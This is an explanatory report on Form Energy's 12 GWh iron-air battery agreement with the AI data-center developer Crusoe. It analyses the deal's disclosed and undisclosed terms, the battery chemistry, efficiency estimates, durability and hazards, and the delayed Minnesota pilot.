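# Form Energy's agreement to supply Crusoe with 12 GWh of iron-air batteries

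## What Form Energy and Crusoe agreed

On March 24, 2026, the American battery maker Form Energy and Crusoe, an American developer of data centers for artificial intelligence, announced an agreement for Form to supply Crusoe with 12 gigawatt-hours of iron-air batteries. Deliveries are to start in 2027, according to the companies' joint statement (Crusoe, 2026). An iron-air battery produces electricity as the iron inside it rusts, and charging it turns the rust back into iron. Form designed its battery to discharge for 100 hours. Lithium-ion batteries, which make up the vast majority of batteries now being added to power grids, typically last about four. In March, Form's first commercial installation was still under construction.

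Form Energy was founded in 2017 and kept its technology secret until 2021. Its chief executive and co-founder, Mateo Jaramillo, previously ran Tesla's energy storage business. Form Energy's *Company Updates* (2026), a slide presentation for Minnesota legislators, reports about 900 employees, more than 400 of them at the company's only battery factory, on former steel-mill land in Weirton, West Virginia. Form's first customer is Great River Energy, a Minnesota electricity provider, and its largest project is a 30 GWh installation that the utility Xcel Energy plans for a Google data center in the same state. Investors have provided most of Form's funding so far, and Jaramillo did not expect meaningful revenue until 2026. Form raised another $750 million in August, bringing the total to more than $2 billion, according to Bonner (2026) in *Iron-air US LDES startup Form Energy secures US$750 million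 Series G financing*. The investors valued the company at $1.75 billion before the new investment, down from roughly $3 billion in 2024.

Crusoe started in 2018 as a bitcoin miner powered by stranded energy, such as oil-field gas that producers would otherwise have burned off, and later applied the same skills to AI. In 2025 the software company Oracle chose it to build the Abilene, Texas campus of Stargate, the data center venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. By June 2026 Crusoe had contracts for 4.9 GW of AI infrastructure, including five large campuses (four in Texas and one in Missouri), and counted more than 40 GW in its development pipeline (Crusoe, 2026). Investors valued the company at $2.8 billion in late 2024 and at $30.9 billion in September 2026, when it raised $3.9 billion, according to *Crusoe raises $3.9bn at a $30.9bn valuation* (Dina, 2026). Where Crusoe has to supply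 its own power, it currently relies mainly on natural gas.

### Power, energy and duration

Two numbers describe the size of a battery order. Power capacity, in megawatts (MW), is the most electricity a battery can deliver at one moment. Energy capacity, in megawatt-hours (MWh) or gigawatt-hours (GWh), is the total electricity a full battery can deliver. Dividing energy by power gives the duration, the number of hours a full battery lasts at full power.

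The joint statement has only the energy figure. The power figure, 120 MW, comes from Spector, in *Crusoe taps not one but two novel battery technologies for AI buildout*, an article for the news site Canary Media that draws on an interview with Jaramillo. The two figures fit together:

120 MW × 100 hours = 12,000 MWh = 12 GWh

Every project on the list that Form showed the Minnesota legislators has 100 MWh of storage for each megawatt of power, from the smallest, at 1.5 MW and 150 MWh, to the Google data center project, at 300 MW and 30,000 MWh. At that ratio, Crusoe's 12 GWh order can deliver 120 MW for 100 hours. Other batteries have different ratios, and the companies advertise the order only in gigawatt-hours, so a reader used to lithium-ion plants can easily overestimate its power. Four-hour lithium-ion batteries storing the same 12 GWh could deliver 3,000 MW, but for only four hours.

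The power figure determines how much data center equipment the batteries can run at once, and the energy figure determines for how long. A data center that draws 200 MW cannot run on 120 MW of batteries, even briefly, unless another source supplies the other 80 MW. The batteries must also be charged with rather more than 12 GWh of electricity from elsewhere, because some is lost in charging and discharging.

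### The published terms and the private ones

The companies call their contract a "strategic capacity agreement". It secures Crusoe a reserved volume of batteries, along with pricing and delivery terms, and Form will make all of the batteries in Weirton. The statement links the deal to what Crusoe calls "bring your own capacity", its practice of securing new power supply along with its computers. The statement contains almost no other details of the contract, and the rest is about jobs, American manufacturing and the growth of AI.

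Jaramillo told Spector the same week that the deal reserves batteries and sets the terms for their eventual purchase, which implies that at least some of the buying is still to come. He also said that Crusoe, which has many projects in progress, "can choose where these first installations happen." The 12 GWh need not all go to one place, and Spector saw no indication that any of it would go to Abilene.

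Crusoe's president and co-founder, Cully Cavness, said onstage at the conference that the batteries would cover the times of year when the grid is most constrained, making more power available to Crusoe's data centers the rest of the time, Latitude Media reported. In that role, a battery would stay fully charged for most of the year. Spector described a different use, in which a data center runs on cheap wind and solar power and draws on the batteries through several days of bad weather. Jaramillo told Axios that the batteries could also be paired with natural gas plants, which he called a perhaps under-appreciated part of the market. The choice affects how often the batteries would cycle and how much they would save, but neither company has publicly committed to one use or named the source of electricity that will charge the batteries.

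The price is also private, since the companies did not disclose the terms of the transaction, according to Energy Connects' *Crusoe Buys Batteries That Last for Days to Power New Data Centers* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. Jaramillo told Bloomberg that Form's technology competes on cost with other resources, including natural gas, but declined to give specifics. "Pricing" in the joint statement could mean a fixed price per kilowatt-hour, or a formula tied to Form's costs or the price of iron. These options would divide the risk between buyer and seller quite differently.

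Neither company has published:

- the sites, or even how many there will be
- a delivery schedule beyond the starting year
- whether Crusoe has paid a deposit, and how large
- what Form owes if it delivers late, and what Crusoe owes if it takes fewer batteries than it reserved
- any guarantee of performance, such as a minimum efficiency, a limit on how fast the batteries may lose capacity, or a share of the year in which they must be ready to run

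Silence on such points is ordinary in commercial contracts. But the last point matters more here than it would for lithium-ion batteries, because their buyers can look up how thousands of similar units have aged. In March 2026 a buyer of Form's batteries had no finished commercial installation to examine, so it would have to rely mostly on a guarantee for protection.

### What a capacity agreement is

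A capacity agreement reserves a volume of a factory's future output at a set price and on set delivery terms. A firm order for a named project also commits the buyer to a fixed quantity for a particular site, where work to arrange land, permits and a grid connection is already under way. The supplier can then plan production around that project's dates.

Form's deal for the Google data center is much closer to a firm order than the Crusoe agreement. Benchmark Minerals' *Form Energy announces largest capacity energy storage system to date* gives the project's location as Pine Island, Minnesota, and its rating as 300 MW and 30 GWh. Fortune (2026) listed 1.4 GW of new wind power and 200 MW of solar to supply electricity alongside the batteries, and gave 2028 as the year of installation. Latitude Media explained in August that the project will sit in Xcel's rate base, the pool of assets on which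 regulators let a utility earn a return through customers' bills, and will be backed by Google's payments. No comparable details of the Crusoe agreement are public.

How firmly the reservation binds Crusoe depends on terms that remain private. Reservations can range from a commitment to pay for the reserved volume, whether or not the buyer takes the batteries, to an option the buyer can let lapse at little cost. Jaramillo's phrase about an eventual purchase sounds closer to an option, but a large deposit would bind Crusoe more firmly, and the companies have not disclosed whether there is one.

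Press accounts described the contract differently. Latitude Media wrote that Crusoe would buy the batteries, and Spector first described a deal to purchase them before he reported Jaramillo's more careful account. World Energy's *Crusoe signs two deals with energy storage firms* (2026) gives the amount as "up to 12GWh". The joint statement does not include "up to", and nothing public shows that the contract treats 12 GWh as a ceiling, though the phrase would be fair if Crusoe is free to take less.

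Energy-Storage.News' *Form Energy signs 12GWh agreement to supply multi-day iron-air batteries* (2026) cautioned that the deal "can be seen as prospective until the first projects are underway". It based this on the record of other non-lithium battery makers. For some years, those companies announced tentative supply agreements with developers, each for several gigawatt-hours, but there was no publicly visible progress afterward.

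That argument rests on how other companies have behaved, so it doesn't prove anything about this contract. Crusoe has more money than most storage developers, and it wanted price and delivery terms in place, which suggests some intention to buy. Jaramillo told Spector that Form had sold out its production through 2028, so a place in the queue is also valuable. But Crusoe can build campuses without these batteries. In Axios' *AI boom is catapulting batteries into mainstream*, Cavness described natural gas as the most scalable power source available today. With that alternative, Crusoe can wait to see how the first iron-air plants perform before it uses its reservation, and "prospective" seems the right word until it assigns batteries to a site.

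Form already includes the deal in its order book, the total volume of batteries it says it has under agreement. National Association of Manufacturers' *Form Energy Triples Commercial Sales and Scales Manufacturing to Meet Demand* gives that total as more than 80 GWh and names Crusoe among the partnerships behind its growth. Crusoe's share would be about 15 percent. The order book therefore combines projects at different stages, from a plant that workers are now installing in Minnesota to a reservation with no specified site.

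### When deliveries begin

Axios reported that Form would deliver the 12 GWh "by 2027". The joint statement's wording is "starting in 2027", which makes 2027 the year of the first shipment rather than the deadline for the whole order.

The second version is correct. The companies used that wording themselves, Bloomberg reported the same, and Jaramillo told Spector that initial deliveries of Crusoe's 120 MW would begin in 2027. His production figures also rule out the Axios version. Form was then expanding its capacity from 15 MW to 50 MW, presumably per year, so Crusoe's order alone would take more than two years to fill at the higher rate, and other customers are waiting. Neither company has given a date for the last delivery.

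Latitude Media went further than the joint statement, reporting that Form's projects for Crusoe should come online in 2027. But Form's experience in Minnesota suggests that batteries can take a long time to start operating after delivery. According to the joint statement, Form had begun delivering the Great River Energy system by March 2026 and expected the full project to come online that year. By October the expected date had moved to 2027, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. The gap between first delivery and operation will therefore be at least nine months, for a system one-eightieth the size of Crusoe's order. A first installation usually takes longer than later ones, but batteries that reach a Crusoe site in the second half of 2027 could still easily start operating in 2028.

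### How large the order is

Crusoe has reserved 12 GWh of batteries, which Spector wrote in March 2026 was more than any existing battery plant on the grid could store. Two large lithium-ion plants that have opened since then each hold 1,600 MWh, so Crusoe's order is seven and a half times the size of either. One is Florida Power & Light's Lansing Smith battery, which Joule Post's *FPL Lansing Smith Battery Tops 1,095 MW of US Storage Switched On* (2026) describes as the largest in Florida by stored energy. The other is at the Green River Energy Center in Utah and is the subject of Bonner's *rPlus Energies’ 1,600MWh Utah solar-plus-storage project begins commercial operation* (2026).

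The order is modest when measured by power. All of Crusoe's batteries together could supply 120 MW, less than a third of the 400 MW that each of those two plants can deliver.

| | Power | Energy | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form's first commercial system, Great River Energy | 1.5 MW | 150 MWh | 100 hours |
| Lansing Smith, Florida (lithium-ion) | 400 MW | 1,600 MWh | 4 hours |
| Crusoe agreement, all sites together | 120 MW | 12,000 MWh | 100 hours |
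| Google data center, Pine Island | 300 MW | 30,000 MWh | 100 hours |

Crusoe uses roughly 120 MW to power one data center building. The Abilene campus began with two 100 MW data centers, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright (2024), which worked on the campus deal. Spector gave about the same figure for the consumption of each of the two finished buildings. The full 12 GWh could run one such building for 120 hours, or five days, with about 20 MW of power capacity to spare.

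The batteries can deliver at most a tenth of the 1.2 GW planned for the whole Abilene campus for Oracle, so they could not carry it overnight, even though 12 GWh equals ten hours of the campus's full demand. Their maximum output is about 2.5 percent of the 4.9 GW that Crusoe had under contract in June. If Form failed to deliver, Crusoe would hardly notice the loss, but Form would lose a customer that accounts for roughly a seventh of its order book.

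### News since March 2026

As of early December 2026, neither company had publicly named a site for the batteries, reported a first delivery to Crusoe or announced any change to the terms. When Form raised its $750 million in August, Bonner listed the Crusoe agreement among the company's recent deals, with the same 12 GWh capacity and no location.

Crusoe's list of possible sites has since changed. In July it announced a further 1 GW campus in Childress, Texas. It has also given up a site in southeast Wyoming, which Google acquired after Crusoe had worked out the approvals and power strategy there. In June, Crusoe mentioned batteries as part of its power strategy, alongside gas, renewables and grid connections, but did not assign Form's batteries to any campus.

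The delay in Minnesota may affect the deal more than any of these moves. Form's first commercial system and its first deliveries to Crusoe are both now due in 2027, so Crusoe will probably have to decide where to put the batteries before any of Form's commercial systems has run for a full year.

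## How the iron-air battery works and what limits it

No full year of commercial operating data is available for Form's batteries, so outsiders have to judge them mostly from their chemistry, which researchers have studied for decades, and from a few tests of Form's own cells and modules.

An iron-air cell has an iron electrode and an air electrode, which is a porous sheet with liquid on one side and air on the other. The liquid, called the electrolyte, is water containing a dissolved alkali, typically potassium hydroxide, whose hydroxide ions (OH⁻) carry charge between the electrodes. Form has described its own electrolyte as water-based, non-flammable and similar to the one in AA batteries, according to Energy Connects' *Form Energy claims new battery for long-duration storage*.

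### One discharge and one charge

During discharge, oxygen from the air enters the air electrode, picks up electrons and reacts with water to form hydroxide ions. These ions cross the liquid to the iron electrode, where iron combines with them and gives up electrons. The electrons can return to the air electrode only through the outside circuit, and that flow is the battery's current. A 2019 review of the research, *Silicon and Iron as Resource-Efficient Anode Materials for Ambient-Temperature Metal-Air Batteries*, gives the reactions along with each electrode's standard voltage, measured against a common reference:

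Iron electrode: Fe + 2 OH⁻ → Fe(OH)₂ + 2 e⁻ (−0.88 V)

Air electrode: ½ O₂ + H₂O + 2 e⁻ → 2 OH⁻ (+0.40 V)

Whole cell: Fe + ½ O₂ + H₂O → Fe(OH)₂ (0.40 + 0.88 = 1.28 V)

Discharging the battery first turns the iron into iron hydroxide, an early step toward ordinary red-brown rust. The hydroxide can oxidize further and yield more electricity at a lower voltage, but most researchers stop the discharge before that point because the more oxidized compounds are harder to turn back into metal.

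Charging reverses both reactions. An outside power source pushes electrons into the iron electrode, turning the iron hydroxide there back into metal, and the air electrode gives off oxygen.

Iron hydroxide barely dissolves in the alkali, so it stays where it forms and the electrode keeps its shape. This also largely prevents a problem of zinc batteries, in which dissolved metal can grow back as needles that short-circuit the cell. But iron hydroxide insulates, so as the layer spreads, it cuts off the metal underneath, and the discharge stops with much of the iron unused. A cell's capacity therefore depends more on the iron's surface area than on its weight. Form uses direct-reduced iron, a porous material that the steel industry already produces in bulk, and its pores soak up the electrolyte, according to Electronic Design.

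### From cell to power block

Form's cell is about a meter tall. Roughly 30 cells make a module the size of a side-by-side washer and dryer, and about ten modules fill a weatherproof enclosure the size of a shipping container. These dimensions come from *Demonstrating an Aqueous Air-Breathing Energy Storage System for Multi-Day Resiliency* (Baldwin, Thompson and Vadivel, 2025), a report by Form staff to the California Energy Commission, which funded tests of the design. According to Form Energy's slides for the Minnesota legislators, four enclosures share water, communications and electrical connections, and several such groups connect to an inverter, which converts the batteries' direct current to the grid's alternating current. Together, the groups and inverter make a power block, the smallest fully working system.

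Each cell stores a lot of energy and releases it very slowly. The second of two modules that Form tested for California delivered about 2.8 kW and 306 kWh, or 94 watts and 10 kWh per cell. At 306 kWh per module, Crusoe's 12 GWh would take about 39,000 modules with 1.2 million cells, in about 3,900 enclosures. CEQAnet's *East Road Storage Project*, a state database entry, describes an earlier design for a 500 MWh California plant with 128 battery enclosures, which implies about 3,100 for Crusoe. That plan also had 32 enclosures for auxiliary equipment, one for every four battery enclosures.

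### Where the electricity goes

Round-trip efficiency is the share of the electricity put into a battery that comes back out. The largest loss in an iron-air cell is probably the gap between its charging and discharging voltages. At 1.28 V the cell's reactions are in balance and no current flows. The cell has to run below that voltage to deliver a useful current, and well above it to charge. Each unit of charge therefore takes more energy to store than it returns, and the difference turns into heat. Much of the gap arises at the air electrode, where the uptake and release of oxygen are both slow. *Active‐Site Interactions in a Synergistic Porous Structured Fe Nanoparticle–Carbon Electrocatalyst* (2026) attributes the low efficiency of zinc-air batteries, which have the same kind of air electrode, to the same two reactions.

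Hydrogen causes the next loss. While the cell charges, some electrons split water at the iron electrode instead of restoring iron. Based on energy alone, hydrogen would form first, because its standard voltage there is −0.83 V, compared with −0.88 V for restoring iron. Charging works only because hydrogen forms slowly on iron, and the margin is small. Measured against the reference electrode that battery laboratories commonly use, iron hydroxide turns to metal at about −0.975 V, according to *Controlled synthesis of various Fe2O3 morphologies as energy storage materials*, and the 2019 review reports that hydrogen starts to form somewhere between −1.00 and −1.20 V, depending on the material. Making hydrogen stores no energy in the battery and uses up water that someone has to replace. The chemistry indicates that this happens mainly during charging, not during discharge as Facilities Dive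 reports.

Iron also corrodes while the battery is idle, a process called self-discharge. The iron reacts with the water to form the same hydroxide as in a normal discharge and gives off hydrogen, but the electrons never pass through the outside circuit. Jim McDowall, a battery storage consultant quoted in Energy-Storage.news' *Google bets big on 30GWh of Form Energy’s iron-air battery storage* (2026), warned that nickel-iron batteries, which have the same reaction at their iron electrode, "self-discharge like crazy". He hoped that Form had solved the problem, perhaps by pumping the iron as a slurry. Form's cells use solid iron electrodes instead, and the company has not published a self-discharge rate.

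The self-discharge rate matters most for the use that Cavness described, in which the batteries stay full for most of the year. If they lost 1 percent of their charge a day, a figure chosen only for illustration, Crusoe's 12 GWh would lose 120 MWh daily. At 40 percent efficiency, replacing it would take 300 MWh a day, a constant draw of 12.5 MW. Keeping the batteries full for a year, without supplying any data centers, would take about 110 GWh, enough for more than three and a half full recharges.

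Pumps, fans and heaters also use energy. Baldwin and colleagues list electrolyte management, air handling, heating and cooling, and gas management among the systems in each enclosure. The air-handling systems have to move a lot of air, because a full discharge of 12 GWh consumes some 4,500 tonnes of oxygen if the cells run at about 0.8 V. Some of this equipment probably has to run between discharges too, particularly in a cold winter, and a laboratory test of one cycle would not measure that energy use.

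The losses within a cycle multiply:

efficiency = (discharging voltage ÷ charging voltage) × share of charge recovered × share left after auxiliary equipment

Form has not published the cell's charge and discharge voltages, so any efficiency calculation has to start from the standard 1.28 V and assume the rest. If the cell loses 0.4 V in each direction, it discharges at 0.88 V and charges at 1.68 V, a ratio of 52 percent. One of the best iron electrodes in the 2019 review recovered 97 percent of its charge. With that recovery rate, and another 10 percent lost to auxiliary equipment, round-trip efficiency is 46 percent. With a loss of 0.5 V in each direction, it is 38 percent. To reach 70 percent on the same assumptions, the voltage loss would have to fall to about 0.14 V in each direction. Better suppression of hydrogen could add only a point or two, so a large improvement would have to come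 mostly from reducing the voltage losses.

### The efficiency figures in circulation

Form does not disclose the battery's measured efficiency. Baldwin and colleagues write only that it is lower than that of lithium-ion batteries and higher than that of systems that store electricity as hydrogen. Figures from outside the company range from 35 to 60 percent.

The lowest figures come from Form, whose presentations between 2021 and 2023 gave 35 to 38 percent, according to Critchley (2026) in *100-hour LDES battery technologies from Form, Noon and Ore*. Critchley adds that the number may have risen since. Peter Kelly-Detwiler, whom Critchley cites, puts it at about 40 percent, as do Ferrell (2026), in *How Iron-Air Batteries Work (And Why They Matter)*, and McDowall, who was going by what he had heard.

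Energy-Storage.news reported that the market research company Energy Solution Intelligence put the round-trip efficiency of iron-air batteries in general at 40 to 50 percent. Facilities Dive has the same range from another outlet, Energy Digital, with the same example of 10 MWh going in and 4 to 5 MWh coming out, so this may well be one estimate repeated. *Ore Energy's iron-air technology* (Critchley, 2026), an article about Form's Dutch competitor, also gives 40 to 50 percent. The highest range, 50 to 60 percent, appears without a source in the same Energy-Storage.news article as the lower estimates.

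About 40 percent seems the best working figure for round-trip efficiency, since it is close to the only numbers that trace back to Form. It is unclear from these accounts whether the figure includes losses from the inverter and auxiliary equipment. The California test measured electricity at the module's own terminals, so its undisclosed result is probably higher than the efficiency of a finished plant measured at the grid connection.

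### Recharging 12 GWh

McDowall calculated that a 100-hour battery with 40 percent efficiency needs 250 hours of charging at full power (100 ÷ 0.40). A complete cycle then takes 350 hours, so the battery can complete 25 cycles a year. At 70 percent efficiency, charging takes 143 hours and the battery can complete 36 cycles a year, 44 percent more.

Applied to Crusoe's order, the same arithmetic gives:

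| Round-trip efficiency | Electricity to refill 12 GWh | Charging time at 120 MW | Full cycles per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 34 GWh | 286 hours | 23 |
| 40% | 30 GWh | 250 hours | 25 |
| 50% | 24 GWh | 200 hours | 29 |
| 60% | 20 GWh | 167 hours | 33 |
| 70% | 17 GWh | 143 hours | 36 |

At 40 percent round-trip efficiency, Crusoe would put in 30 GWh to get back 12 GWh. The lost 18 GWh would run a 120 MW data center building for more than six days. The cost of that loss depends on when Crusoe buys the electricity. Xcel Energy told Energy-Storage.news that efficiency matters especially for a battery in frequent use, and cited capital cost as the reason Form's system was viable.

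McDowall assumed that the battery charges and discharges at the same power, but Form's test modules charged much faster. Baldwin and colleagues report that the second module charged in 63 hours and discharged over 108 to 110 hours. If its efficiency was near 40 percent, it must have charged at roughly four times its discharging power. A plant that could do the same might complete about 50 cycles a year, twice McDowall's figure.

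For Crusoe, though, that would mean drawing about 480 MW to charge batteries that can deliver only 120 MW. A developer that buys storage because power is scarce may not have a connection that large, or may be able to use it fully only when demand elsewhere is low.

In practice, the batteries will rarely charge around the clock. McDowall expects long-duration systems to charge for a few hours a day, after lithium-ion batteries, which waste less energy, have charged as much as they can. At 40 percent efficiency, charging at 120 MW for six hours a day would take six weeks to fill the iron-air batteries. If bad weather emptied them and returned two weeks later, they would be only a third full. Faster charging would help more here than in any other case. At 480 MW, the same six hours a day would fill them in about ten days.

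### How much iron the order needs

In the main discharge reaction, each iron atom gives up two electrons, giving 960 milliampere-hours (mAh) of charge per gram of iron. At 1.28 V, a gram would deliver 1.23 watt-hours. A kilowatt-hour therefore takes at least 0.81 kg of iron, and 12 GWh takes at least 9,800 tonnes. A cell that also used the second, lower-voltage step could in theory need only about 7,100 tonnes.

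Real electrodes use far less of their iron. In the 2019 review, electrodes of pressed iron powder reached 400 mAh per gram, and a sintered one, its particles fused by heat, ran at 192. If the cells discharge at 0.8 V, Crusoe's order would need about 38,000 tonnes of iron at the higher capacity and 78,000 at the lower. A 2022 presentation by Form Energy's co-founder Yet-Ming Chiang equates 2 million tons of iron with 0.5 terawatt-hours of batteries, or 4 kg per kilowatt-hour. At that ratio, 12 GWh would take 48,000 tonnes, which is within the range. According to the same slides, a single American plant produces about 2 million tons a year, so it could supply Crusoe's iron in about nine days, and iron supply is very unlikely to delay the order.

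### How long the cells last

The iron electrode has performed well in laboratory tests. The pressed-powder electrodes survived more than 1,200 full charges and discharges with a bismuth sulfide additive. The bismuth slows the formation of hydrogen, and the sulfide keeps the hydroxide layer from sealing off the metal. The sintered electrode lasted 3,500 cycles without additives and recovered 97 percent of its charge, though 80 percent of its material remained unused. Each cycle took only about two hours, so the test covered less than a year of operation and left little time for slow corrosion damage to appear.

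Those results concern only the iron electrode. Air electrodes have a weaker record, and much of the recent work on them uses zinc-air cells. *Modulation of the Spin State of Atomic Fe-N4 Sites with Interlayer-Adjacent Ir-N4* (2026) describes a zinc-air cell with a new catalyst that ran for more than 550 hours at a low current without significant degradation, and for 120 hours at twice that current. That is a strong result for the field, but 550 hours is only about three full cycles of a Form battery. The catalyst also contains iridium, one of the rarest metals, which would be hard to use in a cheap battery. Ferrell reports that Form took a shortcut in 2020 by buying NantEnergy, a zinc-air battery company with its own air electrodes.

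Form Energy says in its slides that the iron electrode is proven "through decades of life and 1000's of cycles", citing the much older nickel-iron battery. Nickel-iron batteries date from 1901 and do have a long service life, as *The Synergistic Effect of MoS2 and NiS on the Electrical Properties* also notes. But they share only the iron electrode with Form's battery. Their other electrode is a solid nickel compound, while Form's is an air electrode. An air electrode must take in oxygen and release it again, stay wet without flooding, and cope with carbon dioxide, which reacts with the alkali to form carbonates that can clog its pores. The nickel-iron record provides no evidence of how well an air electrode does these things. Since Form relies on that record to show that the iron electrode lasts, McDowall can fairly cite it as evidence of self-discharge.

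Critchley also says that Form's batteries kept over 80 percent of their capacity after more than 1,000 cycles, but gives no source. These cannot have been full 100-hour cycles, because discharging alone would have taken more than eleven years and Form was only nine years old. Shorter or shallower cycles can reveal a lot about wear, but they don't reproduce the conditions of a battery that discharges for four days and sits idle for months. Critchley estimates that a battery with a 20-year life would go through only 500 to 860 cycles.

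The public test closest to real use was a short one that Form ran at its own engineering site in Berkeley, California. The Electric Power Research Institute, an independent research organization, helped plan the test, analyzed the data and visited the laboratory. Baldwin and colleagues report that the first module delivered its rated power for 117 to 126 hours, above the target of 100. Its results are for 23 active cells, while a full module has 30. Form retired it after six cycles because of test-equipment and manufacturing faults. The second module, with redesigned seals, completed four cycles, one of them a compressed version of a year's operation on the grid.

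Form estimates that six full cycles put as much energy through a module as six to twelve months of service. The test therefore shows that a full-size module can do what Form designed it to do, but it provides very little evidence about how the module will perform in year five or year fifteen. Form must know more than it has published, since Ferrell says it has tested 6,200 full-scale cells and 170 modules.

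### Fire and other hazards

Lithium-ion batteries can burn because their electrolyte contains flammable organic solvents. When a damaged cell overheats, reactions inside it can release still more heat, a process called thermal runaway. The solvents vaporize and may ignite, and the heat can set off neighboring cells. An iron-air cell uses a water-based electrolyte instead. It also needs oxygen from outside, which enters slowly even in normal use, so a short circuit can't release the stored energy quickly.

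Safety tests have produced the results expected from the chemistry. When Form short-circuited its cells for the California project, their temperature rose by 5 °C at most, according to Baldwin and colleagues. Form also drained the electrolyte from cells and recorded no safety events. In December 2024 it announced results from UL 9540A, the standard American test method for thermal runaway in batteries. Energy-Storage.news' *Li-ion BESS from Fluence, iron-air batteries from Form Energy* reported that testers short-circuited cells in several ways and overcharged them for seven days without fire or uncontrolled heating. The method has no pass mark, but Matthew Paiss, a fire expert at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, told the outlet that a chemistry with no thermal runaway at the cell level does not need the further tests on modules and whole systems.

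Hydrogen remains a hazard because it can ignite in air at concentrations of about 4 percent. If 3 percent of the charging current went into hydrogen, as the best laboratory figure suggests, and the cells discharged at 0.8 V, one full recharge of Crusoe's batteries would produce about 17 tonnes of it. Each enclosure would release about 50 cubic meters of gas, close to the volume of a shipping container, over at least 63 hours. Ordinary ventilation can easily dilute that flow, but hydrogen could build up dangerously if charging continued after the fans failed. Overcharging produces the most hydrogen, because once the iron electrode is fully restored, most of the current goes into making the gas. The seven-day test is therefore reassuring about the cell, but it is weaker evidence about an enclosure with 300 cells and a failed fan.

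The electrolyte cannot burn, but it is caustic. A leak could injure workers or contaminate soil, and a 12 GWh plant would contain a lot of it. The resolution on Form's planned plant in Mendocino County, included in the California Energy Commission's *Backup Materials for Agenda Item No 06* (2023), requires three measures on hazardous materials. It finds no substantial evidence that the plant would significantly affect the environment with those and the other required measures in place.

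## What Form's first installed batteries have shown

Form's first commercial system is a pilot plant in Cambridge, Minnesota. It has the same 100-hour duration as Crusoe's order but is one-eightieth the size. The plant was still unfinished in October 2026, and no operating data from it are public. The best measurements of Form's batteries come from the two modules that the company tested in California.

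### The pilot in Cambridge

The customer, Great River Energy, is a nonprofit cooperative and Minnesota's second-largest electric utility. Form announced the contract in May 2020, before it had revealed what its battery was made of. AltEnergyMag's *Form Energy Announces Pilot with Great River Energy* (2020) gives the planned size as 1 MW and 150 MWh, or 150 hours at full power. By July 2021, when Microgrid Knowledge's *Form Energy Unveils Low-Cost, Long Duration Battery that Uses Iron and Air* (2021) described the technology, the battery was a 100-hour product. The pilot's power later rose to 1.5 MW, while its energy capacity stayed at 150 MWh. That gives it 100 hours at full power, the same as Crusoe's order, which makes its results easier to apply to that order.

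The batteries are at Great River Energy's peaker plant in Cambridge, which runs only in the hours of highest demand. Great River Energy's *Cambridge Energy Storage Project* describes the pilot as a proof of concept for making the grid more resilient with multi-day storage. The cooperative also wants to add renewable energy, as Minnesota's carbon-free electricity standard requires, without making its service less reliable. It plans to evaluate the system for "several years", according to Energy-Storage.news' *Iron-air ‘multi-day’ energy storage startup Form Energy breaks ground on first pilot*. If each module holds as much as the second California module, the pilot needs about 490 modules in 49 enclosures.

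Form began deploying the first batteries in October 2025, according to Latitude Media's *Form's first 100-hour batteries are hitting the grid* (2025). Jaramillo told Latitude Media that the company had reworked its system "three distinct times" in the previous year. He said a company can only work out how to achieve high uptime and avoid faults once it has put a complete system together. The Cambridge batteries therefore probably differ from the modules in the California test, and Crusoe's may differ from both.

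In March 2026, Energy-Storage.News reported that Form had begun operating the pilot within the past year. That same week, Form and Crusoe said in a joint statement that the full project would start later in 2026. These accounts can both be true if some enclosures were already running, but results from part of the plant can't show how the whole plant performs.

### How the start date moved

| Date of statement | Expected start of operation |
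|---|---|
| 2023 | By the end of 2024 |
| August 2024 | Late 2025 |
| October 2025 | 2026 |
| March 2026 | 2026 |
| October 2026 | 2027 |

Northern States Power Company, an Xcel subsidiary, gave the 2023 date in *Late-Filed Exhibit NSP-20*, which it filed with North Dakota's regulators. The latest date comes from *MIT Technology Review Reports on Form Energy's Iron-Air Batteries for Long-Duration Storage* (2026), a summary of the magazine's article. The expected start was a little over a year away in 2023 and could still have been more than a year away in October 2026.

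Part of the delay arose before any batteries reached the site. Northern States Power expected Form to start manufacturing in mid to late 2024, but the first batteries did not go to Cambridge until October 2025, ten months after the whole plant was supposed to be ready. Installation and start-up account for the rest of the delay and will take at least 14 months, counted from October 2025. It is unclear why the date moved again, from 2026 to 2027.

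### Claims about performance in the field

Form has reportedly claimed that its installed batteries have discharged at rated power for more than 100 hours without a break, have run in temperatures below freezing, and are available over 90 percent of the time. None of these claims has a traceable test report that gives the date, the site and the name of the party that took the measurements. Form's technology page carried no test results in August 2026. The claims therefore deserve little weight for now, though each would matter if Form documented it.

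A 100-hour run by a complete plant would show that the enclosures, controls and inverter can work together for four days, and that new batteries hold the energy they should. Calculating the efficiency would also require measuring all the electricity that went in, including what the fans, pumps and heaters used. One run would not show how much capacity the batteries lose with use.

Cold weather could reasonably be a concern because the battery contains water and needs a steady flow of outside air. Showing that it works below freezing would address this, but the heaters may use a lot of electricity in a Minnesota winter. A useful report would include their electricity use along with the outdoor temperature.

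Availability of 90 percent allows 876 hours of outage a year, or more than 36 days. The effect on Crusoe would depend on how those outages were distributed. If a tenth of the equipment were always under repair, Crusoe could still count on about 108 of its 120 MW. If the whole plant were down at once for five weeks, it could be unavailable on the days Crusoe bought it to cover. The figure also depends on whether planned maintenance counts as an outage. An availability guarantee measured only over the hours when the grid is short of power would protect Crusoe better than one based on a yearly average.

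### What the California tests measured

Only the California modules have detailed public results, and their tests were less independent than Form first planned. The tests were to take place in a laboratory at the University of California, Irvine, but the space needed modifications. Form and the state moved them to Form's own building in Berkeley to save time and money, according to Baldwin and colleagues. Form built the test stand, took the readings and sent them to the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) with a log of events. EPRI's analysis is therefore a good check on the calculations but a weaker check on the readings.

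The published results cover power, energy, and charging and discharging time, but Form withheld the efficiency figure. Apart from the general comparison with lithium-ion batteries and hydrogen storage, it disclosed only that the efficiency was within 0.5 percent of what it expected, and it withheld the expected figure too. This indicates that Form can predict its modules' efficiency, but not whether that efficiency is good.

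The results give almost no information about fade, the gradual loss of capacity. The first module's three full discharges differed in length by up to nine hours, but Baldwin and colleagues don't give their order, so the module's capacity could have risen or fallen by several percent. The second module stored 10.2 kWh per cell and the first 11.2 kWh, both above the target of about 9.3 kWh. The difference between the modules could come from the redesign, uneven manufacturing or ordinary variation between tests, and four cycles on one module and six on another are too few to tell which.

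To imitate real use, Form condensed its own model's hourly forecasts for three commercial projects over a year into a test of 300 to 500 hours, which the second module completed. The test fairly represents how utilities might charge and discharge the battery, but a few weeks of activity can't reproduce months of sitting at full charge, the use that Crusoe's Cavness described.

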